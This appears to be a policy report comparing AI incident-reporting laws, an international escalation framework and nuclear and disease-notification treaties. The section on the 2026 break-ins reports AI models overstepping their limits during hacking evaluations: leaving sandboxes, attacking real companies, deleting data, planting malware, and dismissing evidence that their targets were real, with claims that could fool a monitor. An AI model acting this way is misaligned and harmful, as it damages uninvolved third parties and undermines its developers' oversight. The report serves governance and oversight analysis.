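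Illinois law has the same list of recipients. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities" at its discretion. This wording is not limited to American bodies, so the office could arguably warn the UK's AI Security Institute, but the law does not mention foreign governments or require the office to contact them.

The public will learn little from any of the three states, whose laws exempt the reports from freedom of information requests. Each state will instead publish an annual summary of incidents without naming anyone, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Even the copies of the reports sent to California's legislators may omit whatever a company regards as a trade secret (CalMatters, 2025).

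All three laws also let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead, if the state has recognised that rule as at least as strict. New York would still receive a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities. California's law doesn't require a copy, so the state could have to rely on those authorities to tell it about an incident at a San Francisco company.

### The 2026 break-ins

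On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, reported that an automated attacker had broken into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was a group of its own models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI realised where it came from.

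OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, describes three break-ins that the company found among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment.

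Anthropic found a fourth case in August, which its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. The four cases were:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
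- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers use. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abandon its task.

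In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values or judgement. By September, after closer study, it had concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that their surroundings were real. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

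A regulator who had received a report within 72 hours, before this revision, would have learned what happened but been misled about why. The three American states let developers amend their reports, and signatories to the EU's code have to send updates. But a regulator who acts on the first report needs to treat the company's explanation with caution.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute's testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

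CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. In July, KQED had asked how often this happened at companies that chose not to mention it. Within about two months of that question, three more of the largest developers had acknowledged such incidents.

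### One incident under each definition

The Mythos 5 incident is a good case for testing whether the laws would have required Anthropic to report, because the model caused real damage, over many hours, to organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise.

The 2026 break-ins probably did not meet California's definition of a reportable incident. Nobody stole the model's weights. The break-ins were a cyberattack with no meaningful human supervision, which is one of the kinds of conduct the law associates with catastrophic risk, but the damage was far below $1 billion. Even if Anthropic lost control of the model, no one is known to have died or been physically injured as a result.

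That leaves deception. Anthropic found that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. But it also found that Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation would have fooled one of the company's newer monitoring tools, and it found some weak evidence that the claims did not match the model's internal state. A regulator could reasonably ask whether this counts as using "deceptive techniques". To require a report, though, the regulator would also have to show that the model was trying to get round its developer's controls and that the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which would be difficult on the published evidence.

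California's exclusion for model evaluations is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion covers only deception, and only in an evaluation designed to provoke deception, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models' ability to hack. If one of the 15 systems had belonged to a hospital, and a patient had been injured because the attack made medical records unavailable, that would probably have counted as a loss of control causing bodily injury, and Anthropic would have had to report it even though the model was being tested.

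The New York and Illinois laws would produce the same result once they take effect, because they use the same definition. Their shorter deadlines apply only to incidents that qualify. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's law, told KQED that he still considers it strong, though he accepts that more work remains. Legislators had softened the bill to overcome industry opposition.

The answer is different under the EU's rules, where there is a good case that Anthropic had to report the incident if the AI Act covers the test at all. Article 73 does not apply, because a general-purpose model in a hacking exercise is not a high-risk system on the market, but Article 55 might. It is debatable whether the intrusion did "serious harm to property", since the security company lost credentials and had to deal with a break-in but Anthropic has not reported lasting damage. Under the Code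 of Practice, however, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to start the five-day limit, and the code specifically mentions cyberattacks.

The Opus 4.7 incident might qualify for another reason. If the model's bulk download included Europeans' data, it could have breached a law that protects fundamental rights, because the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU.

Anthropic identified the Mythos 5 incident on 24 July 2026. The table shows when a report would have been due if the incident had qualified and each law had been in force.

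| Law | Can an incident count without injury? | Can it count during a test? | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Only with catastrophic property damage or certain kinds of deception | Yes, except for deception in a test designed to provoke it | 8 August |
| New York and Illinois | As in California | As in California | 27 July |
| EU Article 55, with the code | Yes | Disputed | 29 July |

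China's measures probably would not require a report, because their threshold for leaked personal data is a million people. In the Opus 4.7 incident, which Anthropic thought had the most serious impact of its first three, the model gained access to several hundred rows of data.

### Who was told, and when

Anthropic began its search on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It found the three incidents on Friday and notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday. By the time it published its account on Thursday 30 July, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the attack. Anthropic also told the people who run the public software library.

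In that account, Anthropic does not mention notifying any government. It may have done so privately, and a report to California would have been confidential. But Anthropic gives unusually detailed information about whom it told and when, and it describes only direct contact with the victims and a post on its own website. METR has since agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's employees and records.

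An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face attack. KQED relayed the statement but did not identify the authorities, so it is unclear whether they included the state office that handles California's incident reports.

On 1 August, the day before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that the European Commission was in contact with both companies. Both had already published their accounts of the break-ins.

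The January incident went undiscovered the longest. Anthropic discovered it in August, about seven months after the model broke into the outside systems. The deadlines in these laws all start when a company learns of an incident, so even the strictest could not have led to an earlier warning.

### The European Commission's inquiry and the research exemption

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed in October that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 14 October 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised the Euronews story, the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office had decided that the documents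 the companies disclosed voluntarily were not enough. The Commission can fine a company that withholds information or gives misleading answers in response to a formal request.

The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any organisations based in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). This suggests that the companies had not answered this basic question in their public accounts. Anthropic had understandably withheld the victims' names to protect them, but a regulator needs to know where the victims are based.

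On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission finds that a company broke the Act, it can fine the company up to 3% of its annual sales.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed the same two companies over safety incidents, CBS News reported in October. The agency used its general powers against unfair or deceptive business practices, which apply whether or not a company has filed an incident report.

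The main legal obstacle in Europe is Article 2 of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers contested whether the Act covered these incidents, all of which happened during tests. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since developers test models to find dangerous behaviour before customers do, and would have a reason to test less if they risked a fine for every alarming result.

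People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. On this view, a company would breach that duty by preparing carelessly for the test, regardless of what the model then did. The exemption may still apply, however, since preparing for a test is also part of testing.

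A better argument may be that some of the models were no longer purely research projects. The exemption ends when a developer puts a model on the market. KQED reported that the Hugging Face attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which implies that Sol had already been released. If Sol was on the EU market at the time, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the exemption for that model. The exemption probably fits Anthropic's internal research model well.

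The exemption also has an exception for testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. All of these models reached the real internet, but Anthropic intended its tests to stay inside a simulation. A court might therefore have to decide whether a developer loses the exemption when a test reaches the real world by accident.

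## How an incident trigger works and what it misses

European and American laws determine when a company must report an incident to its own regulator, but not when other countries need to be told. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding this. It starts with 27 possible considerations, drawn from AI laws, incident databases and other industries' emergency procedures, and narrows them to eight.

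An assessor applies the eight criteria in order, as a series of gates, and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means mobilising an international response, and "alert" means sending other countries information or offering them help. "Discard" means taking no international action, although a national authority may still act. Gomez and colleagues did not settle which institution would employ the assessor.

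Two of their test cases show how the gates work. The first is a discrete incident. In September 2025, Anthropic detected and disrupted a hacking group linked to the Chinese state that was using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. The second is a cumulative harm. In January 2026, thousands of unconnected users of the social network X got xAI's model, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people, including minors, without their consent. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of these images an hour.

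### The eight gates

The assessor first decides whether AI helped to cause the incident and records their confidence in that judgement. If the evidence is unclear, the incident stays in the process while someone investigates. Both cases pass with high confidence. The assessor then checks whether the incident is in scope. Some laws exempt military and national security uses, but this framework has no exemptions, so both cases continue.

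At the third gate, the assessor escalates immediately if any of these three things has happened:

- A model has given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has taken the weights of a model that could be seriously misused, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained.
- The developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down an AI system.

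These are pre-harm triggers, because the assessor does not wait for anyone to be hurt. Gomez and colleagues reserved them for situations where there is little time to intervene, severe and perhaps permanent harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. For example, a developer may quickly discover that a thief has copied its model's weights, but not learn for months that the thief is using them to design a pathogen. This gate is modeled on the international rule that countries must always report certain diseases. Neither test case qualifies. The spies used Claude Code, but Anthropic never lost control of it.

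At the fourth gate, the assessor looks for patterns. If a recent incident had the same root cause, the assessor combines the two and judges their total harm. "Recent" means within about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model or dataset, and 60 days for a similar use or group of victims. The window is 90 days when different models independently show the same behaviour, because that evidence has to come from several companies. The espionage had no known precedent, but the Grok images clearly form a pattern, so the assessor treats them as one incident.

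At the fifth gate, the assessor identifies the kinds of harm from a list of ten, including physical harm, financial loss and loss of privacy, and rates each from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). If any kind rates 4 or 5, the assessor escalates the incident. The espionage rated 4 because it had compromised critical infrastructure in several countries, so the assessor could escalate it without going further. According to the paper's detailed results, the Grok images rated only 3, even when combined.

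The sixth gate concerns spread across borders. The assessor escalates if harm is confirmed in two or more jurisdictions. If not, but the harm is still spreading, the assessor considers whether it could cross a border and whether stopping it would require action abroad. Regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations into the Grok images, so that case escalated at this gate.

The seventh gate is for incidents that are over but have done permanent damage with consequences abroad. The assessor estimates the share of the change that cannot be reversed, from 0 to 1, and uses the worst plausible figure until better evidence arrives. For example, if an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, the figure is 1 until someone checks the backups, then falls to 0.2 if engineers can restore 80% of the records. The assessor makes separate estimates for stopping the harmful process, regaining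 control, repairing the technology and restoring society to its earlier state. The Grok images would have given grounds for escalation at this gate too, because nobody can recall them.

The last gate covers near misses. The assessor issues an alert if an averted incident would have rated 4 or 5 and the same fault could affect other developers or countries. Otherwise, the assessor discards the incident.

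### Ten incidents and three outcomes

Gomez and colleagues tested the rule on ten documented incidents. They chose cases of manipulation and psychological harm, loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks, as well as unusual cases that might expose the rule's weaknesses.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage with Claude Code | Escalate | Severe harm to infrastructure |
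| Non-consensual images made with Grok | Escalate | Harm in twelve jurisdictions |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Irreversible harm, including deaths, across borders |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| Russian-linked poisoning of AI training data | Escalate | Severe harm to democratic norms |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss that other platforms could repeat |
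| AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Could become severe if many agents did it |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military use |
| School shooting in British Columbia | Discard | AI flagged the danger but did not cause it |

They also changed details of the incidents to see what would alter the outcome. For example, if a model had helped the suspect in India to produce ricin, the case would have moved from "discard" to immediate escalation. Indian investigators and OpenAI hold any record of the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT, which could settle whether it helped, but the investigators are unlikely to share it.

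Some of the outcomes do not follow from the written rule. The paper discards the military case, potentially the most severe of the ten, as out of scope, although the scope gate has no exemptions. It discards the ricin plot, although it was unclear whether the suspect had used AI and unclear cases should stay open under the first gate. It also rates the combined harm from the Grok images inconsistently, at 3 in one place and 4 to 5 in another.

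A more serious flaw is that the gate for cross-border harm has no minimum severity. If a chatbot wrongly denied a €20 refund to one customer in France and another in Belgium, the rule as written would call for an international response. In the Moltbook case, the database exposed about 35,000 email addresses, whose owners probably lived in several countries, but the assessment relied on common sense and did not count this as cross-border harm. That was reasonable, but another assessor following the text could have escalated the case.

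The test is useful for finding problems like these, but it can't show how accurate the rule is. The same people wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, with no independent set of right answers for comparison. The poisoning of training data is also part of the Russian influence campaign, so there are only nine separate cases. Most of the incidents were notable enough to make the news, so the test also can't show how often the rule would raise a false alarm over an ordinary one. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the role of judgement, and recommend exercises with governments and companies. It would also help to give two outside teams the same few hundred incidents and see how often they agreed.

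### What a trigger needs before it can work

An assessor can apply a trigger only if there is a definition of what to look for and someone has the data to see it. Gomez and colleagues treat definitions, data and triggers as three layers, and argue that a gap in any of them causes the system to miss incidents. For the Grok images, the assessor needed a definition that let thousands of small harms count as one incident, as well as figures on how many images there were and whom they showed. Only xAI has the complete figures.

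Developers usually see the first signs of danger but have the least incentive to report them. Hospitals, police and victims see the harm but often don't know which model was involved. In the Russian campaign, three of the four linked incidents left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors found the connection, so a reporting duty on developers alone would have missed it.

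Automated monitoring does not solve this either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

The break-ins of 2026 show how late evidence can stop the pattern gate from working. An assessor could reasonably have treated OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases as one pattern. But Anthropic did not find its January case until August, and even the 90-day window had closed by the time OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Gomez and colleagues found the same problem in the Russian case, and their framework has no way to reopen a window when new evidence arrives. Starting the window when someone discovers an incident, instead of when it occurs, would fix part of this.

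### Four faults in existing laws

Gomez and colleagues found four features of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 that could cause regulators to miss serious incidents. The most dangerous is that both laws mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed. A developer whose model weights have been stolen can see the theft but not what the thief does next, so it may never observe the harm that would trigger a report.

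The framework's own example of this fault is a poor one, and stolen model weights would be a much better one. OpenAI had closed a user's account over violent activity but did not alert the police, because the case did not meet its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The user later carried out the shooting in British Columbia. This is a strong reason to examine OpenAI's threshold, but the framework excludes the case, and none of its three immediate triggers would have applied.

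The paper is right that SB 53's trigger applies only after harm occurs, but it misreads parts of the statute and makes the law seem stronger on stolen model weights than it is. It places the reporting duty in section 1107 of the Labor Code, and in one passage lists property damage among the results that make a theft of weights reportable. In the text reproduced by AGORA, section 1107 is in the whistleblower chapter, and its broader definition helps determine which employees the law protects. The reporting duty is in the Business and Professions Code, where a theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". An analysis by the California State Assembly has the same wording. If a thief used stolen weights to take $300 million from bank accounts without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it as a theft of weights.

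Gomez and colleagues make the opposite mistake about deaths in one passage, where they put the death of a single person far below SB 53's minimum. The figures they cite define only a "catastrophic risk". A single injury meets the minimum if it results from stolen weights or a loss of control, as they correctly note elsewhere.

The second fault is that both laws apply their reporting thresholds to each incident separately. If a thousand people each suffer a harm slightly too small to report, nobody has to report anything. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance already address this problem by requiring banks to add together IT failures that have the same root cause and occur within six months.

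The third is legal wording that nobody can test quickly. One kind of serious incident under the AI Act is an infringement of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". To apply this definition during an emergency, a company would need a list of all the relevant obligations, a view on what would breach each one, and some sign of a breach that its engineers could detect. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance. For privacy, a regulator might choose the exposure of more than 100 people's medical records. This would be much quicker to apply, but a company could then overlook an equally illegal leak of 90 records. The substitute should therefore add to the legal definition, not replace it.

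Finally, both laws treat harm as a series of separate events, but some harms are continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of serious mental distress, such as psychosis or mania. This harm has no start date, and no single conversation to investigate. Because people use ChatGPT all over the world, it would meet the framework's test for cross-border spread every week, which would make the test useless as a trigger for action.

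### Measuring change in a continuous harm

For harms like these, Gomez and colleagues propose an alarm that goes off when the rate of harm changes abnormally. Banks already treat fraud this way. They expect some losses every week and investigate when losses rise well above the usual level.

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million weekly users, and in a normal week 70 in every 100,000, or 350,000 people, show signs of serious distress. The rate usually stays between 66 and 74 per 100,000, so the developer and its regulator agree that two weeks in a row above 80 will trigger an alert, and two in a row above 100 an escalation.

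The service then grows to 600 million users. At the same rate, the number of people showing signs of distress rises to 420,000, but there is no alert because the chatbot has not become more harmful to each user. The developer then releases an update that makes the model flatter users more, and the rate rises to 86 per 100,000 users in the first week and 88 in the second. The second reading triggers an alert. By then, 528,000 people are showing signs of distress, 108,000 more than at the normal rate.

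This method can miss a slow deterioration if the developer keeps recalculating the normal rate. A rate that starts at 70 per 100,000 and rises by 1 every week will reach 122 after a year, but it will always be only 2.5 above the average of the previous four weeks. A fixed upper limit would catch this. The danger is realistic, since an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude found that moderate and severe signs of "disempowerment", such as a distorted view of reality, became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

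Someone also has to decide that 350,000 people in distress is an acceptable starting point. At present, each developer in effect decides this for itself. The developers' figures also can't be compared, because OpenAI estimates a share of users and Anthropic estimates a share of conversations. Gomez and colleagues therefore want the industry to agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, and only then set limits. That could take years. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a summary of the work, Gomez and Machado accept that provisional definitions would be useful now, "even if imperfect".

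### The OECD's definitions and the balance of errors

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), the most widely used starting point, separates "AI incidents", where harm has occurred, from "AI hazards", where it could occur. An incident can involve injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human, labour or intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition is broader than the EU's definition of a serious incident because the harm need not be serious.

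The OECD's definition of an incident excludes near misses, which it would treat as hazards, while the AI Incident Database, a large public collection, counts them as incidents. Incidents that do cause harm can also be hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated failures are one incident or many. If a model gives the same dangerous medical advice to 1,000 people, a regulator that must act after ten incidents needs to know whether that counts as one incident or 1,000.

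The OECD has also tried to standardise the reports themselves. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* has 29 criteria for describing an incident and leaves countries free to decide how they respond. This division is sensible because a Korean official could understand a Canadian report without the two governments agreeing on policy, but the framework does not require Canada to send the report.

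Currently, too few reports are a bigger problem than too many. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked for incident reporting rules in twenty jurisdictions, using the OECD's definition of a serious incident. Of its 105 records, 27 are provisions that require or recommend reporting, and 78 confirm that there is no such rule. It found 45 provisions on AI governance in Australia and 44 in the UK, but only two in each country concern incident reporting. The OECD runs a public monitor of incidents and hazards, described in its *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), but the monitor relies on mainstream media stories, so it would not include a theft of model weights that a company kept quiet.

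Over-reporting could still become a problem. Sidhu and colleagues point out that people have to check the alerts from automated monitors, and that this work grows with the number of systems. A small agency that receives hundreds of trivial reports a week could easily overlook the one about a missing model.

The threat of fines also makes people less willing to volunteer information to regulators. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studied nine safety-critical American industries and found that few reporting systems try both to learn from mistakes and to punish them. The American aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for groups such as pilots and air traffic controllers. One study estimated that its systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, so a high volume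 of reports is manageable when reporting is routine.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on the event. An unnecessary report of stolen weights may take up a few days of officials' time, whereas a missed theft could leave criminals with a dangerous model permanently. Governments should therefore accept some false alarms for the three immediate triggers and make those reports compulsory. For ordinary harms, they should set a minimum severity below which cross-border effects alone do not trigger an international response. Near misses are best reported through a separate channel that does not lead to fines, because the engineer who prevented the accident may be the only person who knows about it.

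## How states must report nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

Governments already have a legal duty to warn each other about two dangers that cross borders. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has covered radioactive releases since 1986, and the International Health Regulations, overhauled in 2005 and amended in 2024, cover disease outbreaks. People who want an international warning system for AI often use these agreements as models, as Gomez and colleagues did with the health regulations.

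Neither treaty sets a fixed threshold, such as a radiation dose or a number of patients, that always triggers the duty to report. A government usually has to judge whether an event on its territory could matter to other countries. Warnings have come late, or not at all, when a government was slow to make that judgement or unwilling to announce it.

### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

A reactor at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Soviet government made a brief public announcement that evening. By then, European governments had lost two days when they could have kept cattle off contaminated grass.

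Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for peaceful nuclear energy, adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) at a special session that ended on 26 September, exactly five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It took effect on 27 October because it needed the consent of only three states, but it bound only the states that consented.

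The treaty text, which appears in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), makes notification compulsory when three conditions are met:

- The accident involves a listed facility or activity under the state's jurisdiction or control.
- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to.
- The release has crossed a border or may do so, and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

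Suppose the cooling system fails at a reactor 40 kilometres from a border. The operators expect to vent radioactive steam in six hours, and the wind is blowing towards the neighbouring country. The government must give notice before any steam escapes, because a significant release across the border is already likely. If the operators restore cooling in time and a release is no longer likely, the event is a near miss and the duty does not apply.

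The convention does not define "significance" by a dose, a quantity or a distance. A government can therefore give a warning before anyone has measured anything, but a government that wants to stay silent can also decide that a leak won't matter abroad.

The broad list of facilities includes reactors "wherever located", fuel plants, waste stores, transport, and radioactive materials used in medicine, industry and spacecraft. It does not include nuclear weapons. States "may" notify others of accidents outside the list but don't have to.

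When the duty applies, the state must notify the IAEA and every country that is or may be physically affected "forthwith", giving the nature, time and location of the accident. It must then promptly send whatever it knows about the cause, the make-up of the release, the weather, monitoring results and the protective measures it has taken, and update this information as the emergency develops. The IAEA must pass the first warning on to all its members, and each state that has joined the convention must keep a contact point open around the clock.

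The convention sets no deadline in hours and imposes no fine. If two states disagree about whether one of them broke the rules, they must negotiate for up to a year before either can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, and a state can opt out of both when it joins. Even so, the convention specifies who must send a notification, who must receive it and what it must contain. Governments settled none of these for AI at Bletchley, Seoul or Paris.

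### How a government decides whether to report an outbreak

The health regulations have a more detailed trigger, a flowchart in Annex 2. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, provides the full text with the latest changes in its *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

A government first checks whether the disease is smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, or SARS, the respiratory disease that spread internationally in 2003. One case of any of these is enough, and the government must notify WHO. For a second group, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, it must work through four questions. It must do the same for any other event of potential international concern, even if nobody knows the cause:

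- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

The government must notify WHO if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. The annex includes non-binding examples. Infections among health workers suggest a serious impact, and an event can be serious even if there are few or no human cases yet. Enquiries from foreign officials or the international media count towards a yes on the fourth question.

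For example, a provincial hospital might report six patients, two of them nurses, with severe pneumonia whose cause its laboratory cannot identify. The nurses' infections suggest a serious impact, and the unknown cause makes the event unusual. The government would have to notify WHO, even if nobody had died and nobody knew whether the disease could spread abroad. An outbreak of seasonal flu in a nursing home might also be serious, but it would probably not meet a second criterion.

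National authorities must be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours, and must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Together, these limits allow 72 hours to notify WHO after a report reaches the national level, the same as New York's limit for AI incidents.

In practice, a government has some control over when the 24 hours begin. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, British officials seek approval from the health department and notify WHO within 24 hours of confirming a case of a disease on the always-notify list. They may discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO earlier. Waiting for confirmation is a sensible precaution against false alarms, but the deadline doesn't limit how long a laboratory takes to confirm a case.

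A notification does not mean there is an international emergency. WHO must generally keep the details from other countries until a condition is met, such as confirmed international spread. A government therefore risks less by reporting something that may turn out to be harmless.

### Declaring an emergency, and the 2024 amendments

WHO's director-general decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The director-general consults the affected country and a committee of outside experts, which should include at least one expert nominated by that country. The country can argue against a declaration, but it cannot postpone the committee's meeting or veto the decision. The director-general then recommends measures to governments, such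 as screening travellers. These recommendations are not binding and expire after three months unless the director-general extends them.

In June 2024 governments amended the regulations in response to COVID-19. They added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely or at high risk of doing so, threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies, and needs rapid international action. They also added clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause to Annex 2 as an example of what governments must assess, a description that closely matches the first cases in Wuhan. A government that lacks the information to answer the four questions now "should" keep WHO informed, whereas the old text used "may".

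The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. The regulations give governments 10 months to reject a change, and a state that does nothing is bound by it. Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, credits the United States with starting the process that led to the amendments. But the American government formally rejected them on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline (HHS, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations*, 2025). A few other countries also opted out, mainly to protect their sovereignty over health, according to the South Centre (2025), a policy organisation of developing countries.

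The separate WHO Pandemic Agreement can bind only states that ratify it. WHO's members adopted it in 2025, but in July 2026 they were still negotiating a central annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of research on them (WHO, 2026).

### Fukushima and COVID-19

Japan told the IAEA about the emergency at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant on 11 March 2011, the day the tsunami struck, but took much longer to establish how bad the accident was. Its nuclear regulator rated the accident at level 5 on the seven-level international scale on 18 March and raised it to level 7, the same as Chernobyl, on 12 April.

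The convention requires updates only "at appropriate intervals", and later warnings were less prompt than the first. On 4 April, the plant's operator began releasing about 11,500 tonnes of mildly radioactive water into the sea to make room for more dangerous water. South Korea complained that it had received no advance warning. In a report to the IAEA that June, the Japanese government acknowledged that it had not always communicated sufficiently with neighbouring countries about the release.

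COVID-19 tested the health regulations much more severely. WHO's members ordered an independent review in May 2020. Its main report, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), contains a detailed chronology:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 December 2019 | Doctors in Wuhan send a sample from a pneumonia patient to a private laboratory |
| 30 December | The city's health commission alerts hospitals to pneumonia of unknown origin |
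| 31 December | WHO learns of the outbreak |
| 3 January 2020 | WHO formally asks China to verify the reports; Chinese officials provide information on 44 cases |
| 5 January | WHO alerts all governments |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts publicly confirm that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | WHO's emergency committee meets and is divided |
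| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

WHO first heard of the Wuhan outbreak without a formal notification from the Chinese government. Taiwan's disease control agency wrote to ask about media reports, a website that tracks new diseases published a translation of one of those reports, and WHO's office in China saw a public bulletin from the Wuhan health commission. Outsiders therefore detected the outbreak within about a day of the first alert to hospitals.

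The formal procedure was slower. The panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before the declaration. It also thought WHO could have advised countries to assume that the virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise. In an earlier report, covered in UN News' *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response* (2021), the panel had compared the alert system to "an analog system in a digital age". It later concluded that the regulations "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action", partly because they require confidentiality and verification.

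The panel acknowledged that it was judging with hindsight decisions made in great uncertainty. Losing eight days also seems minor compared with losing the six weeks that followed. WHO had already issued its strongest alarm, but many governments apparently didn't understand this. WHO adopted the word "pandemic" in March partly because it was alarmed at how little they were doing.

The United States ranked first on one well-known index of health security, but the panel found that none of the main measures of preparedness had predicted which countries would respond well.

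Warnings were still ignored after COVID-19. WHO declared mpox, a viral disease long present in Central and West Africa, an international emergency in 2022 and again in August 2024. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports on a new study by the same panel. Els Torreele, who wrote the study, said, "A lot of alarm bells were ringing, but nobody was really listening." The study found that wealthy countries received vaccines after the first declaration, while the Democratic Republic of Congo, the centre of the outbreak, had none. By 2023, cases there were rising and a new variant had appeared.

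### When a government says nothing

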